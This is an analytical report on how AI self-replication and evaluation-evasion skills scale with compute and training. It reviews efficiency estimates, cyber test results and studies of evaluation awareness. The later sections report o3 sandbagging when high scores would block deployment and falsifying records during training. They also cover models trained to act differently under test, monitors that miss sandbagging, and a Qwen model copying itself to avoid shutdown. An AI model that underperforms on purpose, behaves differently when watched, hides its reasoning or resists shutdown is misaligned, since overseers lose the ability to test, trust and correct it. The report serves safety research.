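Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute is needed each year to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a roughly threefold reduction each year.

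Ho and colleagues got a higher figure in December 2025 with the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used a formula of the same form as Ruan and colleagues':

S = k log C + b

In the equation S = k log(C) + b, S is the capability score, C is training compute, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant k measures how much additional compute raises the score, and b covers everything else, such as better algorithms and data. k was estimated from three families of Llama models, because the models within each family shared a training recipe, and averaged 0.168. Among leading models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute, so the compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold a year.

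The scores of leading models rose by about 0.55 a year, and the increase in b accounts for 54% of that rise. Depending on which Llama family k is taken from, b rises by 0.1 to 0.5 a year, or between a fifth and nine-tenths of the total. The corresponding fall in required compute ranges from a factor of 1 (no progress) to a factor of 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen capability levels, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. The median line implies that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement implies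 about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold reduction in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Suppose that a replication skill first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimates then imply:

| Annual reduction | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
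| 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |

After two years, the highest answer is 400 times the lowest. Training a model with even 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 A100 processors a week at their rated speed, so only a well-funded developer could do it. Once the developer releases the weights, however, anyone can run the model.

### Why the estimates differ

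The estimates partly measure different things. The threefold figure covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, before developers started training models to reason at length. The MIRI figure measures catch-up, which is how quickly others can reach a known capability with less compute, so it includes post-training and distilled models. Catch-up is the relevant rate for the spread of a replication skill, and it can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on a stronger model's outputs.

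The MIRI estimate is also noisy, because each line is based on only a few models. Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from a 2-fold to about a 30,000-fold reduction a year. A critic argued in the LessWrong comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. The critic withdrew this objection after the author removed both models, which left the median at 16 and lowered the weighted average to 44. The critic still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and partly because reasoning models need more compute to run. The second point also applies to the sixfold estimate, in which b includes any gain from longer reasoning.

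Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but that scale is five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the pattern holds, no single annual rate of efficiency improvement applies to both small and large models.

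Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It acknowledges that an earlier paper by the same author assumed equally good software at every company, and that without this assumption, estimated progress could be up to nine times slower. A rate of several times a year seems reasonable, but the evidence does not support a much more precise estimate.

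### Distillation, reinforcement learning, data and scaffolds

Distillation can save a lot of training compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. BERT analysed text and could not act as an agent, so the saving may be smaller for skills such as managing servers. The 3% figure also excludes the compute used to train BERT, so distillation reduces the compute needed for later capable models but not for the first one.

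In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks with checkable results, and training makes the approaches that succeed more likely. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it, so they could greatly expand the later training without adding much to total compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024 give the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. The saving varies between benchmarks.

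The evidence on cyber tasks is less direct. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks. Only the later version completed the harder network, and it did so in three of ten attempts. AISI does not report what Anthropic changed. Versions of one model usually share most of their pre-training, so further reinforcement learning or fine-tuning is a likely explanation for the improvement.

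An Epoch AI author suspects that better data accounts for most of the measured efficiency gains. Developers now filter web text heavily and add synthetic text and practice tasks aimed at the skills they want. The closest comparison on a replication task comes from Palisade, which tested two 35-billion-parameter Qwen models. The newer one broke into its target more than twice as often. Better data may explain part of that difference, but Alibaba could also have changed the fine-tuning or used more text.

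Scaffolds can raise success rates without any change to the model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models keep submitting answers after their first attempt. Success rates rose by 10.4 percentage points on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. On TerminalBench, the gain was 12.4 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.4 when it did not. An agent that installs a copy of itself can get similar feedback by sending the copy a request. These gains require more inference compute, since every new attempt uses more tokens.

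### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

When training compute and other possible causes grow together, rising scores cannot show which is responsible, but GPT-5 departed from this usual pattern. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. OpenAI instead used more reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Epoch AI suggests that doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time, data and experimental compute while competitors were catching up.

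GPT-5 was nevertheless much more capable. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it scores 2.65 with high reasoning effort, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. That 0.56-point gain is about a year of progress at the frontier. Their conversion from capability scores to time horizons implies that GPT-5 could handle tasks about eight times as long as GPT-4.5 could. With k at 0.168, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute to get the same gain from compute alone. The multiple is about 106 with the lowest value of k and 16 with the highest.

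GPT-5 is clearly a better model than GPT-4.5 despite a smaller training run, which counts against any claim that capability simply follows training compute. Part of the difference comes from inference compute, because GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4.5 does not. GPT-5 never produced a working copy in the Palisade test, however, so general capability does not guarantee replication skill.

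Coding ability, which replication requires, may have influenced OpenAI's choice. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. This is his interpretation of OpenAI's view rather than a test result.

Other models besides GPT-5 have improved without much larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Tripling compute adds about 0.18 to the capability score, but o3 scored 0.91 higher than GPT-4. Extra training compute therefore accounts for at most about a fifth of the improvement, or a quarter with the highest estimate of k. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best results in the original RepliBench paper, so a model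 could do well on replication components without a training run much larger than GPT-4's.

Cost limits how far developers can improve models by increasing post-training compute. By one estimate, they were increasing it tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and tripling it would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

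### Letting a model work for longer

A trained model can also succeed more often if it has more inference compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of cybersecurity tasks by the time a human expert would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best recent models could complete tasks of roughly 2 hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to roughly 14 hours, which is an extrapolation because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

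Multi-step attacks need large token budgets. In "The Last Ones", an agent must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI found that with up to 100 million tokens, the earlier version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. The later version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the agents started with access to it.

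Letting a model work longer on a task costs little compared with training it. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady gains require exponentially more tokens.

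However, more tokens do not make up for a model's lack of ability. On "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving before it reached 100 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues suspect it had reached the limit of its ability. The benefit also varies between tasks. On TerminalBench, raising the budget from about 7 million tokens, near the top of the usual range, to 10 million added only 1.3 percentage points.

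In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated how far inference compute can replace training compute. On a test of science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that models with the full amount reached with 111,300. He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude. He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one with about nine times the training compute of the other. The model with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, which supports calling training compute a "driver" in the weakest sense.

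Inference compute is easy to buy but may be hard for a self-replicating model to find. At 0.39 tokens per second, the speed of Anthropic's television boxes, 50 million tokens would take about four years. The actual time would be shorter, because AISI's token counts include text the model reads, which it can process faster than it writes. Even so, a copy on weak hardware could not make the long attempts that produced AISI's best results.

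### Who gets a capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that gains in compute efficiency have two effects. An access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, because reaching it costs less. A performance effect lets each developer achieve more with the same budget. Large developers also benefit from the performance effect, so they tend to reach new capabilities first, and those capabilities spread as costs fall.

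On this account, the developers with the most training compute get a dangerous skill first, and others get it later, once efficiency gains have reduced the compute required. The delay gives large developers time to discover the skill and governments time to prepare defences. The argument depends on the leaders being able to use most efficiency gains themselves. A small developer that found a much better method and kept it secret could overtake them.

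If a leader has R times as much training compute as a follower, the wait in years is:

log R / log(e × g)

Here e and g are the factors by which efficiency and the follower's compute grow each year. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and that compute grows fourfold a year, the follower would be 11 months behind if efficiency improved threefold a year, 9 months behind at sixfold and 5 months behind at 60-fold.

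The leader's continuing advantage offers limited protection against replication, because a follower's model that can copy itself reliably can still do so when another company has a better model. The better model could help find and remove the copies, but someone would have to use it for that.

### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models provide a rough test of the argument, and they trail closed models, as Pilz, Heim and Brown would predict. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that the most capable models in its cyber tests have always been closed. The best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

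Open-weight models seem to catch up faster on separate skills than on the long sequences of steps that replication requires. AISI tested two of these models on 70 narrow tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the narrow tasks, but on the networks it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it, on the narrow tasks, but on the network "The Last Ones" it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, released seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few networks.

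The estimate compares new open models with older closed ones, so it does not predict when open models will reach today's frontier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warns that its results do not show whether open models will make similar advances. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

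A lag of 4 to 7 months is close to the lags calculated above, but this does not confirm the explanation because AISI's comparison does not include training compute. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 with as much compute as Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, the lag would reflect when each company could afford the run, not how efficiency spreads. Z.ai could also have learned from other companies' methods or models.

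Models small enough to run on cheaper hardware may take longer to catch up than GLM-5.2 did. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* discusses open models that run on a personal computer and concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If that also holds for replication skill, large developers will not be the only ones with it for long.

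### The compute behind efficiency gains

Defenders of the compute explanation can reply that efficiency gains themselves take a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes how a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran its own small tests. The team found that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply scale them up from smaller versions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* likewise attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers at 2023 compute levels. The transformer's advantage would have been much smaller in small training runs.

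Experiments also take up much of the leading developers' compute. According to media reports, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final training run took less. A large model can also produce training data for a smaller one, and the smaller model's compute count then omits some of the compute that went into it.

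Efficiency gains can depend on enormous amounts of compute across the industry, which is a good reply to anyone who concludes from GPT-5 that compute has stopped mattering. This dependence is a weaker explanation of how replication skill spreads, because a developer can adopt a published method without repeating the experiments behind it, or distil a released model without repeating the teacher's training. The model that copies itself may therefore have needed very little of that compute in its own training run.

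## Measurements of evasion skills against model size and training

Evasion is harder to score than replication. A replication test can check whether the copy answers requests, but a model that hides something well looks the same as a model with nothing to hide. Researchers have therefore concentrated on evaluation awareness, which they measure by looking for a signal inside the model, asking the model whether a prompt is a test, or counting how often its reasoning mentions tests. These measures often give different results. The internal signal has no consistent relation to model size, the ability to identify tests improves slowly with size, and how often models mention tests depends heavily on post-training.

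### A reported power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that evaluation awareness grows with scale. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, they report a power law across 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of parameters multiplies the score by the same factor, so tests on small models would predict the results for larger ones.

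Their score comes from a linear probe. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers fed each model about 200 artificial examples that contrast tests with ordinary use, and averaged the activations for each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v for each layer. For a new prompt with activations a, the probe's score is:

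s = a · v

This is the dot product, averaged over the prompt's tokens. A high score means that the activations lean towards the "test" side.

The researchers then scored 400 other prompts, some test-like and some ordinary, and calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A probe that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. For each model, Chaudhary and colleagues took the best layer and reported how far its AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that consistently scored ordinary prompts higher than test prompts also counted as a strong signal.

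This distance can't exceed 0.5, so a power law can't hold indefinitely. If the distance were 0.25 for one model and doubled with each tenfold increase in size, a model ten times as large would reach the limit. The paper draws a smoothed trend line but doesn't give the exponent needed to forecast the awareness of larger models.

There is also little evidence within families. Outside the Qwen family, the paper names only ten models: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. The total of 15 may include Qwen models that the researchers left out of the main analysis. Of these families, only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, and its largest model is an outlier.

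The researchers excluded Qwen 2.5 because its signal peaked in unusual layers and because other studies suggested that Qwen models had been trained on some benchmarks. In the paper's appendix, the Qwen signal does not increase with size, so the exclusion removed a family that contradicted the law. Contamination would be a good reason to exclude Qwen if it had affected these prompts, but the earlier evidence concerned mathematics benchmarks. The researchers also kept Gemma 3 27B, whose signal peaked at layer 3, even though they noticed that it resembled Qwen 2.5 32B, whose signal peaked at layer 2.

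Formatting also affected the score. GPT-OSS-20B produced a much stronger signal with the default chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply) than with two alternatives.

### Results within model families

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied the same kind of probe to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. He also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from a test or from real use. Half came from each source, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

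| Model | Best probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |

With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC in this range has a standard error of about 0.025. The fall from 0.756 to 0.586 in Gemma 2 is far too large to be noise, and the drop between the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models probably is too. If Alibaba trained all six Qwen models on the same 18 trillion tokens, training compute rose about 64-fold from the smallest to the largest, while the AUROC rose by 0.019, which is within the margin of error.

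Manek also checked whether the Qwen models had memorised the prompts. He gave each model the first 60% of a question and compared its continuation with the real ending. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, all 11 models scored between 0.114 and 0.158, and Qwen did no better than the others. These questions were also harder for every model to predict than similar ones from the same dataset, whereas memorisation would have made them easier. The checks do not rule out broader exposure to text about AI testing, but they weaken the case for excluding Qwen.

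The two studies disagree more about conclusions than about data. Both found that Qwen 2.5's signal does not grow steadily with size. Their Gemma results come from different generations, so the decline in Gemma 2 doesn't directly contradict the rise in Gemma 3. Manek also scored models differently, taking the highest AUROC of any layer, so he would ignore a layer at 0.2, which Chaudhary and colleagues would count as a distance of 0.3 from 0.5. That choice could explain some of the decline in Gemma 2. Even so, the results are too irregular for forecasting, because two of the three families with more than two sizes do not follow the power law and the third has an outlier at the top.

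The results in the accuracy column are also mixed. The three larger Qwen models did better than the three smaller ones, but the smallest Gemma model did best of all. A score near 50% does not prove that a model can't tell the prompts apart, since a model that answered "deployment" every time would also score 50%. Manek used only one wording of the question, and another might have given different results.

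### Recognising tests by format or by content

A larger survey, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), found that detection of evaluations improves slowly with model size. It had 37 open-weight models from seven families judge whether chat transcripts came from an evaluation. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans in an earlier study.

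Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07 to the AUROC. Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. At 0.07 per tenfold increase, matching those gains through size alone would take about 5 to 270 times as many parameters. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering, which uses more inference compute, changed the AUROC by less than 0.015.

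Much of this apparent skill was sensitivity to format. Nayan and colleagues repeated the test with 5,733 prompts that varied format and purpose separately, so some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, where chance is 0.5, because it tended to treat anything in benchmark format as a test.

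Model size may have more effect on the kind of cue a model uses to recognize an evaluation. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the stated reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In the two largest models, about 60% of the reasons were of this kind, and about 35% were remembered benchmarks or inferences about the prompt's purpose.

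A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but a second method gave a consistent result. The researchers estimated how much each token contributed to the classification in two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. The larger model apparently drew on more of the prompt instead of relying on a few telltale phrases.

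This supports the compute argument better than the power law does. An evaluator can remove multiple-choice options and other obvious signs of a test, but hiding the test's purpose is harder. In the same study, rewriting prompts to look more natural changed the Gemma 3 model's answer on 46.5% of prompts at 1 billion parameters, 56% at 4 billion and 40.5% at 12 billion, so the trend is not smooth. The evidence covers only six models, all small by current standards, and it is uncertain whether the shift continues in frontier models.

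### Why a signal inside a model is not awareness in use

A probe shows that a researcher can extract information from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Activations also carry information such as the prompt's length and language, most of which has no noticeable effect on any particular answer.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested six open-weight models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters and found a layer with an AUROC above 0.7 in every one. They then had each model answer 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times, and used another model to judge whether the output showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none.

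The probe also did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation between the probe's score and the judge's score stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was no better than a random direction's. But when the researchers pushed the activations towards the test side of the probe's direction while the model was writing, it mentioned tests more often. The models can use this information, though they seldom write about it under normal conditions.

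A model could also recognize an evaluation and act on that without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models deliberately trained to write code in a slightly different style when a prompt looked like an evaluation. When they suppressed every detected mention of evaluation in the models' reasoning, a 7% difference in style remained in one model and a 65.3% difference in a smaller one. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the result doesn't show how common the behavior is, but it does show that counting mentions of evaluation can miss it.

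Nayan and colleagues looked for correlations between six measures of evaluation awareness, including internal signals, detection and changes in behaviour. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. Models that were better at detecting tests gave responses to harmful requests that varied less across situations described as real, hypothetical or graded. The correlation was −0.79, and it hardly changed after controlling for model size.

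On average, the models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests in their original form, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Both cues made the models more cautious, although one suggested a test and the other suggested real use.

### The rise from 2% to 20.6%

The clearest evidence that training can increase evaluation awareness comes from OpenAI's o3. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that o3 became more likely to reason that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The share of samples with this reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of the reinforcement learning that made o3 more capable. OpenAI had not yet given the model any safety training, and the training tasks did not include alignment tests.

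Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) investigated the rise further in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. On capability tests, this kind of reasoning stayed at zero, so the model had not started to call everything an alignment test. But broader reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the task increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain this rise, which also occurred on tasks where reasoning length stayed about the same. OpenAI has seen similar increases in more recent training runs.

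Reinforcement learning could plausibly teach a model to work out what a check tests for, because doing so would help it pass more often. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a small experiment in which a model came to rely more on hints about the reward than on direct instructions as training went on.

The o3 result shows that further training can raise evaluation awareness in a model of fixed size, but not that the amount of compute was the reason. The published figures do not include the compute for this training, and no comparison run used the same amount on something else. The odds of mentioning an alignment test rose almost 13-fold. If this part of the training doubled o3's total compute and compute alone were responsible, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the odds by more than 4,000. A smaller addition would imply an even larger effect. The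 content of the training is a much more plausible cause.

The figures also measure how often the model wrote about tests, not how accurately it recognised them. o3 may have been able to recognise tests just as well at the start of the run and only begun to mention them later.

Another training run supports this reading. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a November 2025 talk by Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, describes a run designed to make a model less deceptive. The researchers had removed examples that mentioned evaluation from the training data, yet the model's awareness of being evaluated still rose. Hobbhahn calls this a very small training run, so the increase needed little compute.

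He also notes that verbalised awareness in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose during training to about the same level as in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic trained the two models with different procedures. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. As with AISI's replication scores, a rise across releases does not show what caused it.

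### Awareness at each stage of training

The Olmo 3 models are more informative because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released versions from each stage of training. After pre-training comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. In the next stage, direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning comes last. Heidari and colleagues measured how often models showed at least weak signs of evaluation awareness after each stage:

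| After this stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference optimisation | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the two models had about the same rate. By the end of training, the larger model's rate was nearly twice the smaller model's. Size may therefore affect how much a model learns from the later stages, though two models are too few to establish this. The pattern did not hold in Qwen3, where the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models had almost the same rate. The largest model in the study, with 49 billion parameters, had the lowest rate.

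By contrast, the probes could already separate tests from ordinary prompts after pre-training, and they improved after supervised fine-tuning. Pre-training seems to give a model the information it needs to recognise tests, while later training largely determines whether the model mentions them.

*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) followed the 32-billion-parameter model more closely, using eight answers to each of 444 harmful requests from safety tests. At the end of pre-training, which normally takes most of a model's training compute, only about 1.2% of its written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate considerably, preference optimisation cut it sharply, and reinforcement learning raised it again by about half on average.

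The training data explain much of the first increase. The example answers for supervised fine-tuning came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of those for a set of 6,735 safety prompts mentioned evaluation. Of the preferred answers for the next stage, which came from a Qwen3 model, 8% did. Olmo probably learned to mention evaluation by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, then did so less often because it was trained to imitate Qwen3's. A model can therefore acquire evaluation awareness, or at least a tendency to mention evaluation, from another model's outputs with little compute of its own.

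One comparison, between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, does support an effect of more training. The two models share the same pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, but the developer ran reinforcement learning for about three weeks longer on Olmo 3.1, which mentioned evaluation roughly twice as often. The extra compute seems to have raised awareness here, whereas preference optimisation also used additional compute and lowered it, so the effect of extra training depends on what the training rewards.

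Safety tests are less reliable if models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Bharadwaj and Kirk summarise an earlier study by the research company Goodfire and AISI in which models mentioned evaluation in about 3% to 6% of answers and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers. Some of that gap arises because the most blatant requests make models both suspect a test and refuse. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared answers to the same prompt, the gap varied widely during training, though it generally grew during reinforcement learning.

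### Sandbagging and hidden reasoning

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, does not seem to require a frontier model. AISI found that even open-weight models several generations behind the leading ones can sandbag subtly when prompted to. Other research shows that models can lower their scores on dangerous tasks while keeping them steady on harmless ones. Larger training runs might still make sandbagging more convincing.

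To check whether models sandbag without such instructions, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests. It found no model that reasoned about underperforming on purpose. If the transcripts were independent and the monitor never missed a case, the true rate would very likely be below about 0.1%. But the monitor could only read what the models wrote, and AISI acknowledges that the monitor might miss some sandbagging. In a few cases, models detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour.

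In newer results for o3, the later training, which included safety training, had opposite effects on two kinds of deception. One test included information that a high score would lead to the model's capabilities being removed and its deployment blocked, but no instruction to do badly. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, the rate of deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% late in the capability training to 10.8% in the released model. On a different test, which gave the model a reason to falsify records, the rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period.

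The incentive also affected how the model reasoned. Evaluation awareness on the sandbagging test increased during capability training when high scores blocked deployment, but not when low scores did. A general improvement in recognising tests would have shown up in both versions.

On the record-falsification test, the share of samples containing reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between late capability training and release. This drop is not necessarily reassuring, because the model may have learned either to behave well for better reasons or to stop writing such reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on ways to distinguish these explanations.

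Monitoring is harder on more difficult tasks. For small models, AISI found that probes detected sandbagging well at every level of difficulty, while monitors that read only the model's output became less accurate on harder tasks. With a larger model that had to use tools, both methods lost accuracy. One likely reason is that people and models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks, so a deliberate mistake stands out less. Sandbagging was also harder to detect in a model trained to imitate a weaker one than in a model told to sandbag.

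More capable models could add to this problem, because they may need fewer written steps to do the same work. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

### Which evasion skills follow general capability

Among evasion skills, recognising a test from its content has the best evidence of a link to general capability. A model must understand what a task is for to do this, and larger models seem to rely less on format. However, the measured gain from size is modest, and none of these studies compared its results with the common factor in benchmark scores, for which size is only a rough substitute.

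Hiding deliberate mistakes in complex work probably also becomes easier as models improve, because a model has to be able to do the work to fail at it convincingly. AISI's results are consistent with this, but they do not cover enough model sizes to measure the effect.

How often a model mentions being tested and whether it chooses to underperform depend much more on the kind of training and on the incentives in the situation. Total compute is a poor guide to these behaviours unless it is broken down by what the compute was used for. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning would add little to a large model's total, but in Olmo they doubled how often the model mentioned being tested.

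## Whether models use these skills without being told to

In nearly all replication tests, researchers tell the agent to replicate or to carry out one of the steps that replication requires. Rising scores on those tests show that models are getting better at copying themselves, but not that they are becoming more likely to try unprompted.

Harm can increase even if a model's propensity to cause it does not. Suppose one model escapes its test environment in 1% of runs and misuses its access in half of those, while another escapes in half of its runs and misuses its access in 1% of those. Both cause an incident in 0.5% of runs, although the first is fifty times as likely to misuse its access once it escapes. If the first model became as good at escaping as the second, with the same propensity, it would cause incidents in 25% of runs. Counting incidents therefore can't measure propensity. Researchers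 have to give a model an opportunity to cause harm without instructing it to do so, and see what changes its behaviour.

### The Fudan upgrade scenario

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that a model copied itself without being explicitly told to. The Fudan researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B a file announcing a system upgrade. According to the file, the current system posed a self-replication risk, so its operators would shut it down permanently and replace it with a new version that would work normally. The prompt asked the model to analyse the file, try to "maintain the system's persistent operation" and preserve ongoing processes during the upgrade. The model reasoned that a shutdown would interrupt those processes and made a complete, running copy of itself on another server.

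The researchers call this spontaneous and attribute it to a conflict between the model's long-term goal and the human's instruction. But the prompt gave the model the goal of staying in operation, the file mentioned self-replication, and a second machine was available. A human administrator given the same request might well start a second copy of the service elsewhere, a common way to avoid downtime.

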